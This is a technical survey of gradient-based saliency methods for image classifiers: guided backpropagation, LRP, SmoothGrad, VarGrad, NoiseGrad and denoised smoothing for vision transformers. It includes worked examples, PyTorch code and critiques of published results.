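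So guided maps of a trained network do contain some information about it. Nie and colleagues compared them with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The pictures looked alike at first glance, but guided backpropagation also removed parts of the background. In their abstract, they call the recovery of the image "unrelated to the network decisions". This is too strong for trained networks, because the convolutional layers that filter the map also affect the decision. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that the map barely reflects which class the later layers predict.

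### Why signals from later layers can disappear

Leon Sixt, who found an error in the original proof of Nie and colleagues' theorem, later studied a related problem with Granz and Landgraf. Their paper *When Explanations Lie* (2019) analyses several other methods that replace the ordinary backward pass with their own rules. Its main theorem applies to the z⁺-rule, which some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use. LRP starts with the logit's value and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until it reaches the pixels.

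Under the z⁺-rule, each unit shares out its relevance in proportion to the positive contributions it received on the forward pass. If hⱼ is the activation of unit j, wᵢⱼ its weight to unit i in the layer above, and Rᵢ the relevance of unit i, then unit j receives:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (max(wᵢⱼhⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(wᵢₖhₖ, 0)) Rᵢ

For a given image, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The backward pass is the product of these matrices, and by the theorem, a long enough product converges to a rank-one matrix. The columns of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of one vector, so its output is always a multiple of that vector too. Scaling the map for display removes the multiple's magnitude, so the later layers can then change at most the map's sign.

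A small matrix A illustrates the convergence. Its columns, (2, 1) and (1, 2), have a cosine of 0.8. The columns of A² are (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a cosine of 0.98, and those of A³ are (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a cosine of 0.997. After three layers, the orthogonal signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore produce nearly the same map.

The columns converge because each new column is a sum of the old ones with no negative coefficients, so it lies between them. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, a matrix with the columns (2, 1) and (−1, 2) rotates every signal by the same angle, so its columns stay at right angles however many times it is multiplied by itself.

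The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. It does not require random weights, so it can apply to trained networks. But it describes an infinite product, and VGG-16 has only 16 layers of weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated products of random non-negative matrices similar in size to VGG-16's layers. The columns became identical to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications.

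The simulation treated every convolution as if its filter covered a single position. With real 3 by 3 filters, convergence across the whole image is slower because each filter mixes only nearby positions.

### Guided backpropagation and the rank-one argument

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because the method's backward pass still multiplies by the ordinary weights, many of which are negative. The backward pass also removes signals based on their own values, so no single matrix describes it for an image. Sixt and colleagues say the method fails for a different reason and cite Nie and colleagues for the theory.

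One study replaced the signal at a late layer with random vectors for 200 ImageNet images, sent these vectors backward by each method's rule, and measured the cosine similarity between the results. The similarity was at least 0.99 for guided backpropagation on trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks, as it was for almost every other modified rule. The results did not converge for DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other.

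This is better evidence than the two histograms for the claim that the units of VGG-16's fully connected layer have nearly the same guided map. It is still incomplete because Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine separately at each position in the convolutional layers. A value close to 1 means that the later layers hardly change the pattern at a position, but they could still make one part of the picture brighter than another.

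A second test compared complete maps for the correct class and a random class using structural similarity, an index that is 1 for identical pictures. The methods that converged scored very close to 1, so any remaining changes in brightness must have been small. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

Converging methods are more sensitive to some changes in the later layers than to others. Zheng and colleagues compared randomising the weights of the upper layers with setting most of them to zero. In the fully connected layers, for example, they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the inputs. Removing weights damaged the map much more than randomising them did. This fits the averaging argument, because random weights still provide many filters to average over, while a nearly empty layer does not. A map that survives randomisation may therefore still depend on the later layers having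 enough active connections.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a guided map shows the image information that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. This could help explain why guided backpropagation outperformed plain gradients in an occlusion test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), even though its maps barely depend on the class. Binder and colleagues also note that later layers cannot respond to a pixel if the early layers do not respond to it. A faithful map should leave that pixel dark for every class, so some similarity between the maps for different classes is legitimate. A correlation of 0.99 between the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes is harder to justify, because maps that similar can show almost no difference between classes in how the later layers use the pixels that the early layers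 pass on.

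## Computing a SmoothGrad map and choosing its settings

SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass as it is and changes the image instead. It adds random noise to several copies of the picture, computes the plain gradient of the same logit for each copy and averages the results:

M(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ)

Here S is the logit of the chosen class, ∇S is its plain gradient, and n is the number of copies. Each εₖ is a new sample of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel and colour channel. The method uses only gradients, so it works unchanged on a vision transformer, unlike guided backpropagation.

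Smilkov and colleagues found jumps in the gradient between two images that look identical and differ by a single sample of noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They therefore proposed averaging the gradient over nearby images, arguing that the average would be more meaningful than the gradient at any one of them. Computing this average exactly is intractable in a space with so many dimensions, so they estimated it from random samples.

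A score with one input shows how such jumps arise:

S(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x)

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, so the score rises at an overall rate of 1. But the gradient is 1 + cos(100x), which swings between 0 and 2. Averaging the gradient over noise with σ = 0.05 brings it within a few millionths of 1. With σ = 0.01, the average still swings between about 0.4 and 1.6, because the noise is too narrow to cover a full period of the ripple.

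In PyTorch, the method is a short loop:

```
def smoothgrad(model, x, c, n=50, level=0.15):
    sigma = level * (2.64 + 2.12)
    total = torch.zeros_like(x)
    for _ in range(n):
        z = x + sigma * torch.randn_like(x)
        z = z.detach().requires_grad_()
        score = model(z)[0, c]
        total += torch.autograd.grad(score, z)[0]
    return total / n
```

The numbers −2.12 and 2.64 are the lowest and highest pixel values after the usual ImageNet normalisation. The class `c` must stay the same for every copy, because if the code picks the highest-scoring class each time, the average may mix maps of different classes. Two quick tests catch most errors. With `level=0`, the function should return the plain gradient. For a linear model, it should return the model's weights at any noise level.

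### The gradient of a blurred score

Let S_σ(x) be the average score over all possible noisy copies of x. A small change to x shifts every copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad's average estimates the exact gradient of a different function, the original score blurred by a Gaussian. This requires a score without sudden jumps. ReLU networks meet this condition because their outputs are continuous, even though their slopes jump. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) express the same average as a convolution of the gradient with the Gaussian's density in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*.

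For example, a single ReLU at x = −0.1 has a plain gradient of 0 because the unit is off. If we add noise with σ = 0.2, the unit switches on when the noise exceeds 0.1, or half a standard deviation, which happens in 31% of draws. The gradient is 1 for those noisy copies and 0 for the rest, so the smoothed gradient is 0.31.

This value is correct for the blurred ReLU but not for the original, whose output stays at zero if x rises slightly. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats the plain gradient as revealing the network's full behaviour, while methods that add noise filter out its rapid variations. SmoothGrad is the better explanation only if those variations are irrelevant to the decision, and the method does not test this.

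Blurring also does little to fix saturation. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, and a noisy copy reaches the sloping part only if the noise is below −1. With σ = 0.2, that is five standard deviations below the mean, which happens in about one draw in 3.5 million. At x = 1.1, just past the start of the flat part, the smoothed gradient is again 0.31. SmoothGrad recovers a saturated feature only when the image is close to the point where the score levels off.

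### The link to LIME

The same quantity arises from a method that uses no gradients. LIME explains a prediction by altering the input many times, recording the model's outputs and fitting a simple model to them, usually a linear one. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a continuous version that adds Gaussian noise, weights all the copies equally and fits an ordinary linear regression. They proved that with unlimited copies its coefficients equal the SmoothGrad map. For noisy copies a of the image, both give input i the value:

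cov(aᵢ, S(a)) / σ²

The proof for SmoothGrad uses Stein's lemma: the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a function of it equals the variable's variance times the function's average slope. Dividing the covariance by that variance gives the average slope. In the ReLU example, a straight line fitted to the outputs around x = −0.1 has a slope of 0.31.

With finite samples, the regression needs far more copies of the image than SmoothGrad does. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, and a regression needs at least that many copies to determine its coefficients uniquely. SmoothGrad gets a derivative for every input from each backward pass. Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds on the number of copies that grow with d ln d for the regression and only with ln d for SmoothGrad, where d is the number of inputs.

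Their experiments covered three datasets with 2 to 15 inputs, using networks with ten units in each hidden layer. The two explanations agreed after about 100 copies, but these results are little guide to how many copies an ImageNet network needs. The theorem does not cover the usual form of LIME, which Sarpong and Commey define as having masks that switch features on and off, weights that depend on similarity to the input, and a penalty for complexity. A comparison can therefore reasonably include both SmoothGrad and ordinary LIME, but continuous LIME with the same σ would only add a noisier estimate of the SmoothGrad map.

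Agarwal and colleagues also bounded how much the ideal SmoothGrad map can change between nearby images. If the gradient's size never exceeds g, the map changes by at most g/(2σ) times the distance between the images. For a single ReLU, where g = 1, the smoothed slope changes at a rate of up to 0.4/σ, close to the bound of 0.5/σ. Doubling the noise halves the bound, so more noise gives a stronger guarantee of stability. This stability is not evidence that the map is faithful to the model, because an edge detector's output is also stable.

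### How many copies

With finitely many copies, the map contains sampling error. In the ReLU example, each copy contributes 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The average of 50 copies has a standard error of 0.46/√50, or about 0.065, so a typical run gives a value between 0.24 and 0.37 instead of 0.31. Halving the standard error takes four times as many copies.

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies. Zhou and colleagues found that the VGG-16 map for a photograph of a dog settled at around 50 to 70 copies. With 100 copies, they still saw specks at the dog's edges and could not make out the details of its face. More copies only bring the map closer to the gradient of the blurred score, which may also be speckled.

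Later work sometimes uses fewer copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses 50 copies and noise at 10% of the pixel range. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) benchmarks SmoothGrad with 20 copies and σ = 0.1. With 20 copies, the standard error in the ReLU example would be 0.10, a third of the value.

A map that no longer changes visibly as copies are added may still be too noisy for a test that ranks pixels. One way to check is to compute the map twice with independent noise and correlate the two signed maps across pixels. If two maps that each average 25 noisy copies have a correlation of r, two maps of 50 copies should have a correlation of about 2r/(1 + r). If r is 0.6, this gives 0.75 for the 50-copy maps, so a quarter of the variance in each would still be sampling error. The check needs no extra copies, because averaging the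 two maps gives the full map.

### How much noise

Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level as σ divided by the range of pixel values. They favoured 10% to 20%, which seemed to balance a clean map against preserving the structure of the image. They judged this by eye on ImageNet photographs, with five gazelle images as examples, and noted that the best level depends on the image.

The noise level is easy to get wrong in code. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, then σ = 0.1 is 10% noise. After ImageNet normalisation the values span 4.76, so the same σ is only 2% noise, and 10% to 20% requires a σ of 0.48 to 0.95. If the code uses each image's own range instead of the dataset's, a misty photograph whose values cover half the scale gets half as much noise.

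These noise levels are much higher than the original argument supports. On a scale of 0 to 255, noise of 10% to 20% has a standard deviation of 26 to 51 grey levels, which is visible as grain. The demonstration that derivatives fluctuate sharply used noise of at most 1% of the range on the usual scales. It supports averaging gradients over images that look identical, but it does not show that gradients at visibly different images help explain the original one.

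*Sampling Matters in Explanations* (2025) argues that noisy copies do not match the distribution of natural images, which can make the explanation less certain. A network trained without noise may respond to the noise in ways unrelated to the clean photograph. The objection is most serious when the network no longer recognises the object in the noisy copies. The loop already computes their logits, so it can record how often the original class still ranks first. If that class rarely ranks first, the map mostly describes how the network handles images it classifies differently.

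Changing σ can also change what the map shows. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains this in terms of frequency, which here means how rapidly the score rises and falls as pixel values change, not how fine the detail in the picture is. Taking a gradient amplifies fast variations, as when a ripple of height 0.01 made the slope swing by 1 in either direction. Adding noise suppresses the fastest variations first. Together, the gradient and the noise emphasise a band of frequencies, and for the signed average, doubling σ halves the frequency at the centre of that band. Two maps with different noise levels can therefore disagree even if each averages an unlimited number of noisy copies.

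### Methods that choose the noise level

Zhou and colleagues trace part of the remaining noise to impossible pixel values. Adding noise to a nearly white pixel often makes it brighter than white. With 20% noise, 12.62% of the pixel values in copies of 1,000 ImageNet photographs were out of range, and every photograph had some. Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own σ according to its distance from the nearer end of the range:

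σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here erfinv is the inverse error function and c is a confidence level, for which they recommend 0.95, making the denominator about 2.24. On a scale of 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 gets σ = 0.22, a bright pixel of 0.9 gets 0.045, and a pure white or black pixel gets no noise.

With AdaptGrad, the amount of smoothing depends on the brightness of the photograph, which has nothing to do with the classifier. A black background would stay unchanged in every copy. AdaptGrad also addresses only part of the objection about unnatural images, because a grainy photograph with every value in range still does not look like the training data. Zhou and colleagues define the share of out-of-range values as SmoothGrad's "inherent noise", but do not measure how much of the visible speckle comes from those values.

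Zhou and colleagues' main numerical evidence for AdaptGrad on ImageNet is sparseness, which is higher when the importance in a map is concentrated on fewer pixels. On VGG-16, AdaptGrad scored 0.561, the plain gradient 0.542 and ordinary SmoothGrad 0.533. A sparser map is easier to read but may highlight the wrong pixels, and they acknowledge that such metrics evaluate an explanation only indirectly. They also describe their choice of c as empirical, so AdaptGrad replaces one setting with another that still has to be chosen.

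Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the σ whose frequency band best matches the classifier's frequencies, either for each image or for a whole dataset. One can instead average over many noise levels, which takes more computation. Because Mehrpanah and colleagues blend the image with noise instead of adding noise to it, their values of σ do not translate directly into the percentages above.

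Both proposals are for averages of squared gradients, where the argument about frequency is weaker. In the ripple example, the average squared gradient approaches 1.5 as σ grows, but it would be 1 without the ripple. The fast variation therefore still contributes to the average, however much noise one adds. For an ordinary SmoothGrad baseline, it seems safer to compute maps at several noise levels, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, and check whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

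### Logit or probability

The choice between logit and probability matters more when gradients are averaged over noisy copies than for a single image. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor only rescales the map for a single image, but it weights each copy differently in an average. A copy with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and a copy with p = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, so the uncertain copy counts about 25 times as much. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the log-probability, which has a weight of 1 − p and raises the ratio to 50.

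Computing a SmoothGrad map from class probabilities gives most of the weight to noisy copies of the image that are hard for the network to classify. Using the logit avoids this weighting, although copies with steeper gradients still have more influence on the average.

### Absolute values and scaling

The formula averages signed gradients, and the absolute value comes afterwards, when making the picture. Reversing this order gives a different method. For the score |x| at x = 0, half of the noisy copies have a gradient of 1 and half have −1, so averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 1.

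For the score |x|, averaging the signed gradients gives 0 at x = 0, where the blurred function is flat. Taking absolute values before averaging instead measures how strongly the score responds in either direction, and gives 1 for both |x| and x. This second method is easy to use by accident, because a function that returns a finished map for one image may already take absolute values before its output is averaged over noisy copies. Averages of squares and variances also discard the sign before averaging, but they behave differently from both methods.

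Taking the absolute value at the end has a small drawback: it makes sampling error look like importance. With 50 noisy copies, the signed average of the gradient of |x| at 0 is rarely exactly 0, and its absolute value is about 0.11 on average. Pixels that do not matter can therefore form a faint background, which fades only with the square root of the number of copies.

Whether to discard the gradient's sign depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures on ImageNet with absolute values, possibly because the sign there depends on context. Brightening a ball may lower the score for "ball" if the ball is dark on a light background, but raise it if the ball is light on a dark background. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient consistently indicates evidence for the class.

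Clipping at the 99th percentile should come last, after averaging the maps and combining the colour channels. Clipping each copy's map separately would change the average, because the extreme values differ from copy to copy.

Some methods also multiply the map by the input to show contributions instead of sensitivity. The product can look sharper than the map because it includes detail from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge between black and white can appear in the product even if the map has no edge there.

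The order of multiplication and averaging also matters, and can even change the sign of the result. In the ReLU example, multiplying the smoothed gradient by the original input gives −0.1 × 0.31 = −0.03. Multiplying each copy's gradient by that copy's noisy value and then averaging gives +0.04, because only copies with positive values have a nonzero gradient. For a baseline, the simplest choice is to leave out the multiplication or report it as a separate method.

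### What the original comparison tested

Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on Inception v3. They had no ground truth, so they inspected the maps for a random sample of 200 images and looked for ones that highlighted the object but not the background. SmoothGrad did this more consistently than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, the same images on which SmoothGrad helped most. The maps were judged by how they looked, as was the choice of noise level, so the comparison is evidence only of plausibility.

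The SmoothGrad paper also compared methods on photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, by scaling the map for each class to the range 0 to 1 and subtracting one from the other. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects best and guided backpropagation worst. The paper did not explain guided backpropagation's weak result, but the result fits the later finding that the method's maps barely depend on the class.

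"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" also reports that averaging maps over noisy copies of the image made integrated gradients and guided backpropagation more coherent. The average of guided maps is not the gradient of a blurred score, however, because the guided rule does not produce true derivatives. Adding noise during training also made the plain gradient cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps. But a network trained with noise is a different classifier, so its maps cannot explain the original one.

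Smilkov and colleagues left open why SmoothGrad works. They suspected that it removes meaningless fluctuations in the gradient, but thought noise might affect some textures more than others. In that case, part of the improvement on uniform backgrounds would come from the photograph's texture rather than the pixels the classifier relies on.

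## Choosing among the noise-averaging variants

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of the noisy copies, so a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign ends up close to zero. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad summarise the same gradients in ways that keep such a pixel. If gₖ is the plain gradient for the k-th noisy copy, M is the SmoothGrad map, and squares apply to each entry separately, the other two maps are:

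- SmoothGrad-Squared: Q = (1/n) Σₖ gₖ²
- VarGrad: V = (1/n) Σₖ (gₖ − M)²

Multiplying out the last square gives V = Q − 2M² + M² = Q − M². The SmoothGrad-Squared map Q is therefore the VarGrad map V plus the square of the SmoothGrad map M.

Two pixels and two noisy copies are enough to reverse a ranking:

| Pixel | Gradients | Mean | Mean square | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
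| B | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks B first, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank A first. Squaring a finished SmoothGrad map differs from SmoothGrad-Squared. It gives 0 for A and 1 for B here, and it always ranks pixels in the same order as the map's absolute values.

All three maps can be computed from the same n backward passes by keeping running totals of the gradients and their squares. PyTorch's variance function divides by n − 1 by default, which would give pixel A a variance of 8. Using this divisor rescales the whole variance map without changing the pixel ranking, but the identity above no longer holds exactly.

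### What each summary counts as important

SmoothGrad gives a high value to a pixel that consistently pushes the score in one direction. SmoothGrad-Squared also gives high values to pixels that strongly affect the score in varying directions. VarGrad measures only the variation, so a pixel with a strong but constant influence gets zero. For the linear score S(x) = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, SmoothGrad returns (3, −0.5), SmoothGrad-Squared returns (9, 0.25), and VarGrad returns (0, 0), even though the gradient explains this model completely.

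The score with a ripple, x + 0.01 sin(100x), shows the opposite problem. With wide noise, VarGrad gives about 0.5, and all of it comes from the ripple, which changes the score by at most 0.01.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, derived this property of VarGrad with Taylor series. For a score with one input, the leading terms are:

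SmoothGrad ≈ S′ + (σ²/2) S‴ + …

VarGrad ≈ σ² (S″)² + …

With many inputs, VarGrad's leading term for pixel i is σ² times the sum of all squared second derivatives involving pixel i. The series does not contain the gradient at the original image, so Seo and colleagues conclude that VarGrad is independent of it. This can be shown more briefly, since adding a linear function to the score shifts every gₖ by the same amount and leaves their variance unchanged.

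Maps that are independent in this sense can still be related. Suppose the score is a single ReLU with input weights wᵢ, and the unit is on in a fraction p of the noisy copies. SmoothGrad then gives pixel i the value pwᵢ, SmoothGrad-Squared gives pwᵢ², and VarGrad gives p(1 − p)wᵢ². If p is strictly between 0 and 1, all three rank the pixels by the size of their weights. The rankings can differ when the score combines many units, because VarGrad emphasises units that are on in about half the copies and excludes those that are always on.

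Seo and colleagues also claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, since they find no smoothing term in its series. They seem to have misread their own result. Together, the terms are the Taylor expansion of a Gaussian blur applied to the gradient, so the series agrees with the usual account of SmoothGrad.

The series is also a poor way to calculate either map. It requires a score that can be differentiated many times, and a ReLU network's score cannot. Seo and colleagues justify the assumption by citing proofs that neural networks can approximate any smooth function, but a given network can still be non-smooth. For a single ReLU at x = −0.1, every derivative is zero, so the series gives zero for both methods. With σ = 0.2, the correct values are 0.31 for SmoothGrad and 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.21 for VarGrad.

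For photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared is the more natural choice for ranking pixels, because the sign of a pixel's gradient often depends on context. The squared and variance versions also do better in retraining experiments, which are covered later with the other pixel-removal tests. SmoothGrad is preferable when the direction of the effect matters, as with white digits on a black background. VarGrad is harder to justify as an explanation, since a gradient that stays the same across the noisy samples adds nothing to its score, but it does show where a gradient taken at one point is unreliable. A comparison can include all three without extra passes through the network.

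### Smoothing the maps of other methods

The same averaging works with any attribution map E:

M_E(x) = (1/n) Σₖ E(x + εₖ)

Adebayo and colleagues define both SmoothGrad and VarGrad in this general form. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes SmoothGrad as an extension of other gradient-based methods rather than a method of its own. The name is ambiguous, so a paper that lists "SmoothGrad" as a baseline should state which map was smoothed.

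Averaging over n noisy copies takes n times as much computation as making one map. With 50 copies, guided backpropagation takes 50 backward passes, while integrated gradients with 50 steps along each path takes 2,500.

Smoothing guided backpropagation may make its maps look better without making them more informative. If each map largely reproduces the noisy copy of the photograph it was computed from, their average should be a cleaner reproduction. Averaging does not restore the negative signals that the guided rule removed, so there is little reason to expect the smoothed maps to separate classes better. They are useful mainly for checking whether a new method improves on guided backpropagation only by reducing visual noise.

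Smoothing changes what integrated gradients attributions add up to. For each noisy copy, they add up to F(x + εₖ) − F(x′), where x′ is the reference image. Their average therefore adds up to the network's mean output over the noisy copies minus F(x′), so completeness holds for that mean and not for its output for the original image, F(x).

The measured benefit of smoothing is small. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs and tested whether the highest-ranked pixels fell inside a box around the digit. Smoothing raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.640 to 0.668. It lowered the score of GradientSHAP, which already averages gradients over noisy inputs and several reference images, from 0.452 to 0.423.

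The smoothed version of Grad-CAM averages n coarse maps and takes n backward passes. Grad-CAM already averages each gradient over a whole feature map, which should remove much of the pixel-level noise, so there is less reason to smooth it unless the concern is that small changes to the image alter the map.

### Adding noise to the weights

NoiseGrad leaves the image alone and perturbs the network. It multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, computes the map and repeats:

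NG(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ E(x; W · ηⱼ), with ηⱼ drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ

FusionGrad perturbs both, averaging over m noisy networks and n noisy images:

FG(x) = (1/mn) Σⱼ Σₖ E(x + εₖ; W · ηⱼ)

Bykov and colleagues observed that noise at 10% to 20% of the pixel range is strong enough to push many images across the decision boundary, and suggested that SmoothGrad works because it benefits from the steep gradients there. Under this hypothesis, noisy copies that the network classifies differently provide useful signal, whereas an earlier objection treated them as contamination. The hypothesis guided their approach of perturbing the weights, which moves the boundary towards the image instead.

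The hypothesis also gives a rule for setting the noise level, which is to raise σ until the network loses about 5% of its accuracy above chance. For a 1,000-class network with 76% accuracy, this means a fall to about 72.2%. On the digit images, the maps located the digit better as the noise increased to roughly this point, then worse. This result fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit almost any alternative, since too little noise would leave speckle and too much would ruin the network's predictions.

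Noise in the weights and noise in the image have different effects. For the single ReLU at x = −0.1, NoiseGrad would need a negative multiplier to switch the unit on, which is five standard deviations from the mean at σ = 0.2. It therefore gives essentially zero, like the plain gradient, whereas SmoothGrad gives 0.31.

The main test used 256 of the digit images and a nine-layer residual network, with the plain gradient as the map to improve:

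| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Change under small perturbations | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Lower values are better for the change under perturbations, and higher values are better for the other measures. Localisation is the share of the box that the top-ranked pixels cover, and a random map would score 0.25. Localisation is more meaningful here than on ordinary photographs because the backgrounds were unrelated to the digits, so using them would not have helped the network. Faithfulness is the correlation between the importance of a set of pixels and the fall in the score when those pixels are turned black.

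Most of the improvement in localisation comes from SmoothGrad. Perturbing the weights most clearly improves stability, but an unfaithful map can also be stable. Bykov and colleagues report that FusionGrad's overall lead is statistically significant, but its gain of 0.023 in faithfulness over SmoothGrad is small compared with the standard deviation across images, which is about 0.15.

On 250 ImageNet photographs, NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad scored almost the same on localisation (0.685 and 0.688) and faithfulness (0.034 and 0.033). FusionGrad scored higher on both, with 0.747 for localisation and 0.041 for faithfulness. In the same table, the faithfulness values for integrated gradients are identical to those from the digit experiment, so they are probably a copying error and should not be used as ImageNet results.

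NoiseGrad needs about 25 to 50 noisy networks, with one backward pass each for the plain gradient. FusionGrad uses 10 noisy networks and 10 noisy images, or 100 passes under the formula above. Counting passes understates the running time, because each sample also requires fresh noise for millions of weights. On an 18-layer residual network, NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad for plain gradients and twice as long for integrated gradients, with 100 samples in both cases.

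A map from either method describes a collection of networks whose weights are near those of the network under study. FusionGrad makes sense as a strong additional baseline for testing a claim that a new method is more stable than SmoothGrad. Keeping the weights fixed is safer for questions about one particular set of weights.

### Noise and denoising for vision transformers

A vision transformer's attention layers produce maps of their own, and small changes to the image can alter these too. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, add Gaussian noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones), and pass the result to the transformer:

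w(x) = Z(T(x + ε))

Here T is the denoiser and Z produces the attention map. One can average the maps over several draws of noise. The denoised copies look much more like photographs than SmoothGrad's grainy ones, which partly answers the objection that noisy images are unlike the training data. However, the map depends on a second large network, which may add or remove details.

Hu and colleagues call the result a "faithful" vision transformer. Their definition requires that, for every image within a distance R of the original, at least a fraction β of the k highest-ranked patches stay the same and the predicted probabilities change by no more than γ. With k = 10 and β = 0.8, for example, at least eight of the top ten patches must remain. These conditions describe stability, so a map that always marked the centre of the picture would satisfy the requirement on patches.

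Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, replicated the work and suggested calling the result a robust transformer instead. They also found that one of the original theorems fails in a boundary case, and they could not follow the proof of another, which is meant to give the noise level that guarantees stability. The proof of their replacement theorem derives a minimum amount of noise, but the theorem as printed gives a maximum, which zero noise would satisfy. The experiments therefore support the method better than the guarantees do.

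These experiments altered each image slightly to mislead the network, by up to 8/255 per pixel value, and measured how well the maps still separated the object from the background. The table gives the replication's pixel accuracy for two transformers of similar design, ViT and DeiT, before and after adding denoised smoothing:

| Map | ViT | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.60 |
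| Attention rollout | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.68 → 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| LRP | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.79 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and transformer attribution combines gradients with relevance scores. Transformer attribution gained most overall. It scored 0.80 on ViT without an attack, so smoothing recovered a little over half of what it had lost under attack. The results for DeiT contradict the claim that the method improves any map it is applied to.

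For transformer attribution on ViT, the original paper reported a similar rise, from 0.73 to 0.76. Kurek and colleagues noticed that the values in its table rise in fixed steps: smoothing adds exactly 0.03 on every measure, and each method scores 0.02 above the next on nearly all of them. Only two entries across three networks and three datasets break the pattern. Independent measurements are rarely this regular, and the replicators never obtained the up-to-date code, so their own numbers are safer to use.

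Denoising takes most of the computing time. The replication used two noisy copies per image and 45 denoising steps for each, so every image needed 90 steps of a large diffusion model before the attribution method started. Processing 4,276 images took about ten hours instead of one. The extra time is reasonable if someone might tamper with the images. For ordinary photographs, the segmentation scores under attack are no reason to prefer the denoising method to SmoothGrad. Those scores also measure agreement with the object's outline, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

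### Changing the network instead of the map

Training can also make the plain gradient smoother. If L is the training loss and y the correct label, the two usual approaches minimise different averages over the training images:

- Training with noise: the mean of L(x + ε, y), with random ε
- Adversarial training: the mean of max L(x + δ, y), where δ is the most harmful change within a small limit

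For training with noise, the evidence is the visual comparison by Smilkov and colleagues. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tests adversarial training in more detail and combines it with feature-map smoothing. A small block after the first group of convolutional layers blurs each feature map A with a Gaussian filter G, mixes the channels with learned weights C, and adds the result to the original:

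A′ = A + C(G(A))

The blur combines neighbouring positions in the picture, whereas SmoothGrad blurs the score across neighbouring images. The paper's theoretical argument for smoother training uses a one-layer model, whose gradient is stable if the activation function has low curvature. A ReLU has no finite curvature at its kink, so this result does not apply directly to the ReLU networks common in practice.

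On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient's score on a pixel-removal test was 0.13 with ordinary training, 0.13 with adversarial training and 0.19 with the blur added. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24. Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable relative to changes in the logits. The blur restored some of the lost stability, but very little on CIFAR-10, where the instability score rose from 2.33 to 2.55 with adversarial training and fell only to 2.54 with the blur.

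The networks became much less accurate. On ImageNette, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% with both adversarial training and the blur. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 90.9% to about 81% in both cases.

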